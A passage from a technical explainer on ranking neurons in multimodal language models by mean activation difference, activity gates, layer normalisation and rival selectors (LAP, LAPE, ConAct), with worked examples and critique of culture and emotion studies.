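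The emotion study raises the same doubt, though less strongly. Its revised version renames a rival selector from CAS to ConAct and reports the same MAD figures as the first version for steering on IEMOCAP and on MELD, a second collection of emotional speech. One would expect the same figures whether the signed contrast of M was correct from the start or Zhao and colleagues used the firing-probability formula throughout.

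The papers alone do not show which formula produced the October results. Zhao and colleagues name a public code repository for the culture study, and the scoring function used for those results would be the most direct evidence. One could also run both formulas and see which reproduces the table. The models in the study always choose their most probable output, so a rerun with the same division of the questions should come close to the published figures.

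The answer affects what we can learn from the experiments. Apart from random selection, the other selectors in the culture and emotion studies use only how often neurons fire, while the mean activation difference also used how strongly they fire. In the emotion study's first version, Zhao and colleagues conclude that selectors based on magnitude or contrast isolate neurons better than those based on frequency or entropy. If the MAD figures come from firing probabilities, neither study has tested whether strength helps. The good results would then come from the comparison between groups, and the case for using M would rest on the argument that strength ought to matter.

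## Why do rare, strong activations mislead the score, and what does an activity gate do?

When a neuron activates far more strongly on a few tokens than on the rest, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail, those few tokens can determine its mean positive activation, M. Another sample of questions would then give a different M. In the first version of the culture study, Zhao and colleagues add the activity gate to avoid choosing neurons that "spike rarely but strongly".

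### How far a mean can move by chance

Suppose that a neuron fires on each token with probability P, independently of the other tokens and always at the same strength. The strength then cancels out of the relative error of M:

(standard error of M) / M = √((1 − P) / (P × T))

The product P × T is the number of tokens on which we expect the neuron to fire, so the error depends almost entirely on that count. In the worked example, neurons 1 and 2 both have an M of 0.30 on group A, but neuron 1 fires on 600 tokens and neuron 2 on only 20. Their relative errors are about 3 per cent and 22 per cent respectively.

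A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand at a strength of 300 also has an expected M of 0.30. But in a sample of 1,000 tokens, it has a 37 per cent chance of never firing, which gives an M of zero, a 37 per cent chance of firing once, which gives 0.30, and a 26 per cent chance of firing at least twice, which gives 0.60 or more.

The problem is worse than the formula implies, because tokens from the same question are not independent. If all 20 of neuron 2's activations come from one odd picture, the sample contains one relevant event rather than 20.

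### How large activations get in gated MLPs

Extreme values are common in these models, and they interfere with quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) studied this problem in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*. They ran 512 text samples through several models and recorded the inputs to the matrices in each layer. In models with gated MLPs, the largest values appeared in a few early and late layers, at the input to the MLP's final matrix. That input is the full product, g_n v_n.

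The spikes fell on only a couple of tokens in a sequence, such as the marker that opens the text, a newline or an apostrophe. The largest spike came at the first occurrence of such a token. Yang and colleagues measured the ratio between the token with the largest values and the median token at 128 places in Mistral-7B, and it was above 49 at three of them. Rounding the activations to 8 bits at the four places with the highest ratios raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.35 to 69.45. Doing the same at four places with mid-range ratios left it at 8.35.

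*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a gated MLP produces such values. The few neurons responsible have two input weight vectors that point in almost the same direction, so u_n and v_n grow together. For the tokens that spike, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so g_n is close to u_n and the product grows roughly with the square of the input. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the largest value in the residual stream reached 3,818. It reached 12,275 when they trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

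These figures overstate the problem for a score that uses only the gate activation. If g_n and v_n are equal, a full product of 900 comes from a gate activation of 30, which is still 60 times the strength at which neuron 1 fires.

The largest spikes also seem to come from few places. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the values on a few tokens grow several hundredfold. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single coordinate of one MLP block's input controls whether the spikes appear. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Sun and colleagues trace them to the MLP blocks of the fourth and fifth layers. Neurons of this kind could make up only a small part of a list of 5,300.

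Many of these spikes have little to do with what a text is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.4 per cent of the vocabulary produces a spike when placed first in the input. Such a spike occurs once per question in every group, so the subtraction removes most of it, but some can remain if the groups differ in average question length. Suppose a neuron reaches 100 on the first token and is zero on every other token. If questions about Ireland average 400 tokens and the others 500, its M is 0.25 for Ireland and 0.20 for the others, so the difference in length alone gives it a score of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues mask special markers, but this avoids the problem only when the token that spikes is one of those markers.

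Spikes that depend on particular words are more likely to differ between groups. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model of that name, describes some common token pairs that triggered extremely large activations. If such a pair is more common in questions about one country, a neuron that spikes on it could score high for that country.

All these studies look for the largest values in a model. They show that gated MLPs can produce rare spikes, but not how heavy-tailed an ordinary neuron's gate activations are.

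### An older warning from vision networks

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) found that measures based on means can make units look far more selective than they are. The paper tested the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which divides the difference between two means by their sum. The main test case was AlexNet, an image classifier, using the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

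In one of the network's last hidden layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on the index, which has a maximum of 1. Only 14 scored above 0.9 on precision, the largest share of a unit's 60 most activating photographs that come from one class. In an analysis that used the top 100 photographs instead of the top 60, the hidden unit with the highest index in the whole network, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11. Another unit had an index of 0.93 and a precision of 0.01.

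Gale and colleagues use invented data to show how this can happen. If a unit fires for nothing outside a class of 100 photographs, its index is 1 whether it fires for only one of them or strongly for all 100.

The mean activation difference is less vulnerable because it doesn't divide by the overall strength. If both units fire at a strength of 1, the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. The first unit gets the same score as the second only if its single activation is 100 times as strong, so the criticism applies to neurons with heavy-tailed activations rather than to all rarely active neurons.

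Gale and colleagues also set a higher standard than the culture study needs. One unit they examine fires for about 94 per cent of the monarch butterfly photographs and about 17 per cent of all photographs. Since only 1,241 of the photographs show monarchs, more than 99 per cent of the photographs that activate the unit above its best threshold show something else. Gale and colleagues reasonably conclude that it isn't a butterfly detector. But in the culture study, Zhao and colleagues claim only that some neurons respond relatively more to one culture, and a neuron like this one would satisfy that claim.

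### The gate and how strict it is

The gate keeps a neuron for a group only if the neuron fires often enough there:

keep neuron n for group c only if P_c ≥ p_th

The threshold p_th is the 95th percentile of the firing probabilities pooled across all neurons and groups. A neuron can therefore pass for one group and fail for another.

By construction, about 5 per cent of neuron-group pairs pass the activity gate, and the score ranks only those. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 530,000 neurons, so with 25 cultures there are about 13 million pairs, of which about 660,000 pass, or 26,500 per culture on average. For each culture, the method then selects 1 per cent of all neurons, about 5,300, which is roughly one in five of those that passed.

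Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, computed the 95th percentile threshold for 11 programming languages and English. It was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. Tang and colleagues got 0.515 for natural languages in LLaMA-2 70B. In all three models, a neuron had to fire on more than half of a group's tokens to pass.

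If we apply a threshold of 0.55 to the worked example, neurons 2 and 5 fail for group A, with firing probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10. Neurons 1, 3 and 4 pass. Neuron 1 now leads with a score of 0.20, followed by neuron 4 with 0.15 and neuron 3 with zero. This is the result we wanted, but neuron 1 passed narrowly. It fires on 60 per cent of A's tokens and would have failed if it had fired on 50 per cent.

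Such a high threshold must pass largely the same neurons for every culture, because a typical neuron's firing probability in Qwen2.5-VL-7B varies by only a percentage point or two between cultures. A neuron that fires on 70 per cent of the Irish tokens probably fires on about 70 per cent of the Japanese ones too. The method therefore ends up choosing, from neurons that fire often for every culture, those that are somewhat more active on the target.

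If the threshold in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is anywhere near 0.55, the gate excludes most of the neurons that look most specialised, meaning those for which the standard deviation of P across cultures is larger than its mean. Zhao and colleagues report about 65,000 such neurons in this model, or 12 per cent. Suppose one of them has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The largest of n values cannot exceed μ + σ√(n − 1), so with 25 cultures and μ below σ, the neuron's highest firing probability is less than 5.9σ. To reach 0.55 for even one culture, it needs a σ above 0.093. Across neurons, σ averages 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so few neurons can vary that much.

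The gate also favours neurons that respond to whatever makes up most of the input. If two thirds of a question's tokens are image tokens, a neuron that fires on every word but on no image token has a firing probability of 0.33 and fails the gate.

### Where the 95th percentile came from

Zhao and colleagues took the gate from the entropy method of Tang and colleagues, where it solved a different problem. That method is used to find neurons whose firing is concentrated in one or two languages, and it first rescales each neuron's firing probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling removes all information about how active the neuron is. Firing probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0 become 1, 0 and 0, and so do 0.00001, 0 and 0. Without the gate, a neuron that almost never fires could look perfectly specialised.

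The mean activation difference doesn't have this problem. A neuron that is almost always silent and never strongly active has a small M, so it gets a low score without any gate. This method needs the gate only to guard against rare spikes, and we have little reason to expect the percentile used for the entropy method to suit that purpose too. Even for the entropy method, Kargaran and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

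The amount of data also differs. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand fires about 100,000 times in a sample of that size, and the relative error of its M is around 0.3 per cent if the tokens are independent. In the culture study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 39 correct answers on Japan. Protection against flukes matters much more with a sample that small, and a much looser gate might be enough with sufficient data.

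### Gating on the target group or on the best group

One can also apply the threshold to the group on which a neuron fires most. A neuron that passes for at least one group then stays in the ranking for every group.

This version suits the entropy method, which gives each neuron a single score for all languages. Tang and colleagues first require a neuron to pass for at least one language, then check each language separately and count the neuron as specific only to those where it passes. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) use the same two checks. The second paper explains that the first check removes inactive neurons that get a low entropy "trivially". Because it doesn't fix the number of neurons per language, its lists for Llama-3.1-8B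 range from 1,150 neurons for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh.

For the mean activation difference, the gate needs to apply to the target group. Suppose A is the target, and a neuron fires weakly on 60 per cent of B's tokens and spikes on 2 per cent of A's. A best-group gate keeps the neuron in the ranking for A because it is active on B, and the spikes then give it a high score. A gate on A removes it from the ranking.

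The choice of gate also matters for the later formula, which ranks neuron 5 first for A. A best-group gate at 0.55 would keep it in first place, because the neuron fires on 60 per cent of the tokens in B and C. A gate on the target group would remove it from A's list. Most neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fire about equally often on all cultures, though, so in practice the two gates should usually agree.

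### Reliable neurons that the gate removes

The gate removes neuron 2 because the neuron fires on only 20 of group A's 1,000 tokens. Whether this is a good decision depends on where those tokens are. Suppose group A consists of 50 questions with 20 tokens each. If all 20 activations come from one unusual question, neuron 2's high score is a fluke. But if the neuron fires on one token in each of 20 questions, say on names that occur only in questions about A, it is one of the best indicators of the group.

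K, S, P, M and the score are the same in both cases, so no threshold on any of them can distinguish the cases. A telltale name usually makes up only a small share of a question, and a neuron that responds only to such names cannot pass a threshold near one half.

Counting the questions in which a neuron fires, instead of the tokens, would distinguish the two cases, because the fluke fires in 1 of the 50 questions and the reliable neuron fires in 20. This requires one more running total per neuron and group, which goes up by one at the end of each question in which the neuron fired. Gale and colleagues similarly recommend judging a unit by how many inputs of a class it responds to and how often it responds to inputs outside that class.

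However, the simple count doesn't work on long inputs, because a neuron that fires on 5 per cent of tokens at random will almost certainly fire at least once in a 300-token question. For realistic inputs, we would have to count only activations above some level, or compare the neuron's average on each question.

### Trimming, capping and standard errors

Several standard statistical methods make a mean less sensitive to extreme values. The table shows some of them applied to the two versions of neuron 2, assuming that the neuron never fires in B or C.

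| Measure for group A | All 20 activations in one question | One activation in each of 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Firing probability | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of questions with any firing | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Score without the top 2% of tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Score with activations capped at 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Score without the top question | 0 | 0.29 |
| Score divided by its standard error across questions | 1.0 | 5.7 |

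A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the largest values. Trimming the top 2 per cent of tokens removes the fluke but also the reliable neuron, as the gate does. Neuron 1 hardly changes, because its values are all about the same size. Trimming whole questions works better here, because the reliable neuron loses only one of its 20 activations.

Capping replaces any activation above a limit with the limit itself. With a cap of 2, neuron 2 drops to 0.04 and neuron 1 stays at 0.20. The cap also connects M and P, the two formulas called mean activation difference. A high cap gives M. As the cap approaches zero, every activation above zero ends up at the cap, so the capped mean divided by the cap approaches the firing probability, which gives P. A cap between these extremes gives a compromise between the two formulas. However, a cap that suits one layer may be too high or too low for another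 if their activations differ in scale.

Dividing the score by its standard error measures how large the difference is relative to its variation from question to question. One first averages the neuron's positive activations within each question. For the fluke, one question has an average of 15 and the other 49 have zero, which gives a mean of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.30. With equally long questions, a neuron that fires in only one question gets a ratio of exactly 1, however strong its spike. The reliable neuron has an average of 0.75 on 20 questions and zero on 30, so its standard error is about 0.05 and its ratio is 5.7. Of the measures in the table that take strength into account, this one seems the most promising for small groups. But it favours neurons with a tiny but very consistent difference, so it probably needs a minimum score as well.

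No published study appears to compare these variants as ways of selecting neurons for a group, and existing experiments give only indirect evidence. Tang and colleagues tried a version of their entropy method that used mean activation values instead of firing probabilities. Switching off the neurons it selected for one language also damaged others. For example, switching off the Indonesian neurons affected Spanish. The version with firing probabilities separated the languages more cleanly. Rare spikes could explain this, but so could other differences between the two measures.

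Researchers have tested caps on activations inside models, either to stabilise training or to study extreme values. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash found that clipping activations did negligible harm, because normal activations rarely exceeded the limit. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models of about 393 million parameters, one with the standard SwiGLU block and one with a smooth cap on both branches of the block. After training on 10 billion tokens, the capped model scored 34.9 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 34.2 for the standard model, and 24.5 per cent on another, compared with 25.9. In the capped model, a gate activation cannot exceed 4, so a neuron that fires on 2 per cent of tokens cannot have an M above 0.08. If such blocks become common, rare spikes will affect the score less, even without an activity gate.

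There is little direct evidence for the gate either. Zhao and colleagues say their main October 2025 results come from the gated score, but they report no matching run without the gate, and the results may come from the firing-probability formula instead. Their revised emotion study also defines the score by firing probabilities, so a rare spike has little effect even without a gate.

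## When do scores need to be normalised across layers?

The mean activation difference is in the same units as the gate activation, so a layer with larger activations tends to have larger scores. Since the ranking puts neurons from all layers in one list, most of the selected neurons can come from such a layer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 decoder layers of 18,944 neurons each, and the method selects about 5,300 neurons per culture. All of the selected neurons could therefore come from a single layer, where they would make up about 28 per cent of the neurons.

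Even a moderate difference in scale can let one layer supply most of the selected neurons. If the scores in every layer follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in 27 layers and 0.5 in one other, the cut-off for the top 1 per cent is about 0.32. About 93 per cent of the selected neurons then come from the layer with the larger spread. If all the layers had the same spread, that layer would supply under 4 per cent.

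### How activation size changes with depth

Most studies of how activation size changes with depth measure the residual stream. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest values in each layer. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the residual stream's largest value jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more gradually and often peaks in a late layer. The highest value was 8,256 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

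A high plateau in the residual stream doesn't mean that the neurons in those layers have large activations. In the models that *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* covers, one layer produces the jump to this plateau, because the weights of its normalisation step and its MLP are unusually large and line up with each other. The residual connections then carry the large value through all later layers.

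Each MLP block also normalises its input, which removes the overall size of the residual stream. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector x by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, γ:

MLP input = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of x²)

If the whole residual stream becomes a hundred times larger, the MLP's input stays the same. The size of a layer's gate activations therefore depends on the gain, the gate's weights W_u, and how closely those weights align with typical inputs.

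The gain changes with depth in many models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examines it in 16 pretrained models. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily with depth, and about 99 per cent of the coordinates follow nearly the same curve. Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen3 8B show a similar rise, but Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 7B show no clear trend.

If the gate's weights stay the same, doubling the gain γ doubles u_n, and the gate activation more than doubles when u_n is positive. But gate activations don't necessarily rise with the gain, since the weights may shrink to compensate. For example, doubling γ and halving both W_u and W_v would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

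Averaging M over the neurons in each layer is a direct check, and it requires only the totals S and T that the method already stores. Chen and colleagues recorded gate values before the nonlinearity, but their layer curves show maxima in the residual stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. These maxima are a poor guide to M because each can come from a single token.

### Dividing by the layer's spread

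In the October 2025 version of the culture study, Zhao and colleagues offer layer-wise z-normalisation of M as an option, though they did not use it for their main results. Z-normalisation subtracts a mean from each value and divides the result by a standard deviation. Its effect on the score depends on which values the mean and standard deviation come from.

The simplest choice is to use one mean μ and one standard deviation σ for the whole layer, taken over all its neurons and all groups. Each M_c becomes Z_c = (M_c − μ) / σ, and the score becomes:

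Z_c − (mean of Z over the other groups)

= (M_c − mean of M over the other groups) / σ

= MAD_c / σ

The mean μ is in both terms, so it cancels, and the normalisation only divides each score by its layer's standard deviation.

Dividing each score by its layer's standard deviation can reverse the order of two neurons. Suppose neuron X has a score of 0.04 in a layer with a standard deviation of 0.02, and neuron Y has a score of 0.4 in a layer with a standard deviation of 0.5. Y ranks far above X on raw scores, but after normalisation X has a score of 2 and Y has 0.8.

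The standard deviation used to normalise the scores mostly reflects that some neurons in a layer are always more active than others, not how much a neuron's M would vary between samples of questions. A normalised score of 2 is therefore not evidence that the difference is statistically reliable.

A few extreme neurons can also distort σ for their whole layer. Suppose M has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across all but ten of a layer's 18,944 neurons, and those ten each have an M of 10. They raise the layer's standard deviation to about 0.25, which cuts every other neuron's normalised score by 60 per cent. A measure of spread that ignores extremes, such as the range of the middle half of the values, would avoid this.

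### Standardising each group separately

One can instead compute a separate mean and standard deviation for each group within the layer. The means then no longer cancel. If the standard deviation is the same for every group, the score becomes:

(MAD_c − average MAD_c of all neurons in the layer) / σ

This also removes any shift that the whole layer shares. Suppose the average neuron in X's layer is 0.03 more active on the target than on the other groups, while Y's layer has no such shift. X's score falls to (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.02, or 0.5, and Y again ranks above X.

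| Neuron | Raw score | Layer's standard deviation | One mean for the layer | Separate mean for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Whether to remove a shared shift depends on where it comes from. If the Irish questions happen to have larger pictures, and most neurons in a layer respond more to image tokens than to words, the shift comes from picture size and we should remove it. But if many neurons in the layer do respond to Irish content, subtracting their average removes part of the response we want to measure. Standardising each layer separately is therefore risky if we want to know which layers respond most to a culture.

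### When normalisation is needed

Normalising is most justified when researchers rank neurons from different layers in one list by raw magnitude and use that list to say which layers hold the neurons. If activations are larger in layer 20 than in layer 5, a raw ranking will probably find more "Irish neurons" in layer 20 even if both layers are equally selective.

Dividing all of a layer's scores by the same σ does not change their order. Selecting a fixed share of each layer, such as the top 1 per cent, therefore gives the same neurons with or without normalisation. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that would be about 189 neurons per layer.

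In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) seem to use such a quota to find neurons tied to personality traits. For each neuron, they subtract the average activation on text that shows little of a trait from the average on text that shows a lot of it. They keep the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, provided the differences are also large relative to the spread of each neuron's activations. In LLaMA-3-8B, this gives about 70 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. They call the cut-off "global" when they define it, but later describe choosing a proportion of neurons per layer, which better fits the similar counts across layers.

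A per-layer quota gives a layer with no useful neurons as many places as a layer with hundreds. It also fixes the distribution of selected neurons over layers in advance, so that distribution can't be reported as a finding. Zheng and colleagues instead plotted each layer's activations in two dimensions and used only the layers where high-trait and low-trait text formed separate clusters, starting at layer 12 in LLaMA and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B.

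Dividing each neuron's difference by that neuron's own standard deviation, as *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) does, also removes the layer's scale.

### Firing probabilities also differ by layer

Firing probabilities need normalisation less, because they always lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the scale of activations. Multiplying u_n by ten doesn't change its sign, so P stays the same. Differences in activation size between layers therefore don't affect the later formula for the mean activation difference, |P_c − P̄|.

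Differences in how often neurons fire can affect the mean activation difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of positive activations by layer in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, using Wikipedia text in seven languages. The share varied about tenfold between layers for the gate activation, but stayed within 0.002 of one half in every layer for the full product.

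Such variation affects a score based on differences in P. If neurons in one layer typically fire on 4 per cent of tokens, a neuron there must double its firing probability on the target to gain 0.04. In a layer where neurons typically fire on 40 per cent of tokens, a relative increase of 10 per cent gives the same gain. An activity gate with one threshold for all layers also favours the second layer, and normalising M does not restore the neurons that the gate has removed.

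### Do larger activations matter more?

The main argument against normalising is that a large activation may have a large effect. A neuron adds g_n v_n w_n to the residual stream, so if everything else is equal, a gate activation ten times as large adds a vector ten times as large. If we want neurons that affect the output, we may not want to rank a difference of 0.04 above a difference of 0.4.

Normalisation can also give high scores to neurons whose activations differ between groups only by chance. In a layer with a standard deviation of 0.02, a chance difference of 0.04 gives a score of 2, and chance differences of that size are more likely for a small group such as Japan. Even if the layer carries no information about culture, the neurons with the largest chance differences would still make the list. A raw ranking has the same problem in layers with large activations, where chance differences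 are also larger.

But everything else is rarely equal, so two neurons with the same gate activation can have very different effects. The length of a neuron's push is |g_n v_n| × ‖w_n‖, where ‖w_n‖ is the length of its output weight vector. One could try to correct for these differences by weighting the score. *NEAT* (2025), a study of how to find neurons for a concept, includes three simple scores among its baselines: the length of the output vector, the size of the activation, and the product of the two. Each one ranks the neurons of all layers together.

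That product makes sense for the older MLP, where a neuron has a single activation. In a gated MLP, multiplying M by ‖w_n‖ leaves out v_n, so the result is partly arbitrary. One could double the weights that yield v_n and halve w_n without changing the model's output, but the weighted score would fall by half. To avoid this, one would have to average |g_n v_n| × ‖w_n‖ over the tokens, which requires recording both branches of the block.

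The effect of a push depends on its length relative to that of the residual stream, because later blocks normalise the stream before they use it. A push of length 5 changes their input much more when the stream has length 50 than when it has length 5,000. The effect also depends on the push's direction, which may have little influence on the answer.

A gradient captures all of these factors, at least for small changes. Arora and colleagues take the difference in a neuron's activation between two matched sentences, such as one beginning "The parents" and one beginning "The parent", and multiply it by the gradient of the output score. The result is in units of the output, so neurons from different layers are comparable without normalising. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen this way were enough to account almost fully for the model's choice of verb form. The method needs a specific output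 to measure, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is", while the mean activation difference needs only labelled inputs.

### Where the selected neurons are

In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues plot how many neurons each selector chose in each layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, the selected neurons generally cluster in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8. The mean activation difference selects few neurons from layers 15 to 18, while ConAct's selections are spread more evenly over the middle and late layers. Pangea-7B shows much the same pattern, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the two models being built on closely related language models.

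In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, by contrast, the mean activation difference mostly selects neurons from layers 15 to 24, while ConAct chooses relatively more from layers 0 to 6. Zhao and colleagues describe the overall pattern inconsistently. In the introduction to the published version, they describe concentrations in "mid-to-late layers", but in their summary of the results they say that the neurons cluster in early to middle layers.

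If the scores came from M, the pattern in LLaVA could partly reflect activation size. Its language model is a version of Mistral 7B, and Srivastava and Kanan found that the gain before the MLP rises with depth in Mistral 7B, among other models. A raw ranking would then tend to rank neurons in later layers higher. But activation size alone would not explain why the concentration ends at layer 24 of 32. The gain has no clear trend in Qwen2.5, so there is less reason to expect this bias there, but we can't rule it out without measurements of M by layer.

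If the scores came from firing probabilities, as the evidence on the two formulas suggests, activation size can't explain the gap at layers 15 to 18 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neurons there may respond similarly to all cultures, or they may fire so rarely that even a large relative change gives a small difference in P. Only the first explanation would suggest that these layers matter less for culture.

Dividing each score by its layer's spread would help to distinguish these explanations. If layers 15 to 18 still supplied few neurons, it would be more plausible that those layers respond similarly to all cultures. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of raw and normalised mean activation differences, and Zhao and colleagues report none in the October version, where they introduce normalisation as an option. Producing both rankings would take little extra computation, because they use the same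 stored totals. Switching off the neurons from each list would then show which list has the more specific effect.

### Random neurons from the same layers

The uneven distribution over layers also complicates experiments in which researchers switch neurons off. Zeroing several thousand neurons in layer 0 might do more harm than zeroing the same number spread over the whole model, regardless of which neurons are chosen. A control that draws random neurons evenly from all layers can't detect this effect.

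In the October version, Zhao and colleagues describe a layer-matched random control for CAS, the earlier name for ConAct. It draws as many random neurons from each layer as CAS selected. If switching off the selected neurons does more damage than switching off this random set, the difference cannot be due to the layers they come from. But the control is matched to CAS, and it is a poor match for the mean activation difference in LLaVA, where one method favours layers 15 to 24 and the other selects more from layers 0 to 6.

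In the published version, the random baseline is a set of neurons drawn uniformly from all layers, and the same set is used for every culture. Switching off these neurons changed 4.7 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, compared with 12.0 per cent for neurons chosen by the mean activation difference. In LLaVA, the figures were 7.0 and 7.7 per cent, a gap small enough that the choice of layers could explain it.

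Neurons that the same selector chose for other cultures are a better control for depth, because they mostly come from the same layers. The pooled Spanish-speaking group is an exception. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, its neurons are more concentrated in layers 0 to 5 than those of other cultures, so comparisons with this group may partly reflect differences in depth.

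## How does it compare with other ways of ranking neurons by activation?

Most alternatives to the mean activation difference use the same kind of recordings but compute a neuron's score from its activity on each group differently. In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues compare the mean activation difference with three selectors based on firing probabilities, called LAP, LAPE and ConAct. Other researchers divide a difference in means by the spread of the neuron's activations. The five neurons in the worked example, with group A as the target, show where these methods give different results.

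### LAP: how often a neuron fires

Activation probability (LAP) ranks neurons by their firing probability on the target group:

LAP_c = P_c

The idea is that a neuron the model needs for Irish questions should be active on them. But LAP uses only the target group, so it also gives high ranks to neurons that fire on every kind of input. In the worked example, neuron 3 comes first for A with 0.90, although it fires just as often on B and C. Neurons 1 and 4 tie at 0.60. Zhao and colleagues break ties by how far a neuron's firing probability on the target exceeds its highest probability on any other group, which puts neuron 1 second.

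In a real model, LAP's lists for different cultures are likely to be nearly the same, because most neurons fire about equally often on every culture. Consistent with this, switching off LAP's neurons for one culture changed answers about other cultures as often as answers about that culture. The activity gate can't fix this, because the neurons with the highest firing probability are the ones that pass it.

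Tang and colleagues use a stricter form of LAP as a baseline, counting a neuron as specific to a language if it fires on more than 95 per cent of that language's tokens. A neuron that fires this often in one language is probably very active in the others too. The baseline showed no clear language-specific pattern.

### LAPE: how concentrated the firing is

Activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the entropy method of Tang and colleagues, from which Zhao and colleagues took the activity gate. With p_c for a neuron's firing probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, the score is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

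LAPE = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is zero if a neuron fires for only one group, and reaches its maximum, log n, if the neuron fires equally often for all n groups. Neurons with the lowest entropy rank first.

In the worked example (with natural logarithms), neuron 2 ranks first with an entropy of 0, followed by neuron 4 (0.69), neuron 5 (0.91), neuron 1 (0.95) and neuron 3 (1.10). Neuron 2 has an entropy of 0 because it activates only 20 times, always in group A, and the activity gate was designed to remove neurons like this. Applying the gate removes neuron 2 and leaves the others in the same order, with neuron 5 ahead of neuron 1. About 92 per cent of neuron 5's rescaled total lies in B and C, while neuron 1 has 60 per cent in A and the rest split between B and C. This gives neuron 1 a slightly higher entropy, although most people would call it more specialised than neuron 5.

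When a neuron's firing varies only slightly between groups, its entropy is close to

log n − (σ/μ)² / 2

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of P across the groups. For such neurons LAPE is therefore a ranking by relative variation.

The entropy is also a single number per neuron, and it doesn't show which group the neuron belongs to. Assigning the neuron to a group takes a second rule, such as Tang and colleagues' check of each language against the activity threshold. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this check assigned 836 neurons to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the six other languages.

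Zhao and colleagues use a different second step in the October version of the culture study. They form a pool of low-entropy neurons, assign each one to the culture on which it fires most, and then rank each culture's neurons by firing probability, using entropy only to break ties. This is a hybrid of LAPE and LAP. They don't report the size of the pool. If it is large, the final list will again favour neurons that fire often, so the weak results for LAPE in the culture study may reflect this second step rather than entropy itself.

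### ConAct: the gap to the runner-up

Zhao and colleagues proposed their own selector, contrastive activation margin (ConAct, earlier CAS). It assigns a neuron to the group on which it fires most often and scores it by its lead over the group in second place:

ConAct = P_top − P_second

For every other group, the neuron scores zero or is left out of the ranking. The rationale is that a neuron specific to one culture should respond clearly more to that culture than to any other, not just more than its average response.

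| Neuron | Mean activation difference for A | LAP for A | LAPE (low ranks first) | ConAct for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0 |

ConAct ranks neuron 1 first by a wide margin. Neuron 2 is second, but its score of 0.02 would be too low for it to be selected in a model with half a million neurons. Neuron 4 scores zero because it fires equally often on A and B.

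Apart from ties, this method puts each neuron on at most one group's list, whereas the mean activation difference can put the same neuron on several. If the lists for Brazil and Ireland share no neurons, an experiment that switches off Brazil's neurons leaves all of Ireland's on, which should by itself reduce the damage to answers about Ireland.

With only two groups, the runner-up is the same as the average of the others, so ConAct becomes the difference in firing probability between the two groups. Zhao and colleagues use this two-group form in their study of cognitive impairment, so their results support comparing mean firing as much as they support using a margin.

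The margin is noisier than a comparison with an average. If every culture's estimated firing probability has the same standard error, s, the difference between two particular cultures has a standard error of 1.41s, while the difference between one culture and the average of 24 others has a standard error of 1.02s. Noise also affects which culture has the highest estimate. If a neuron fires equally often on all cultures, the highest estimate tends to come from a culture with few correct answers, such as Japan, because estimates based on fewer answers vary more.

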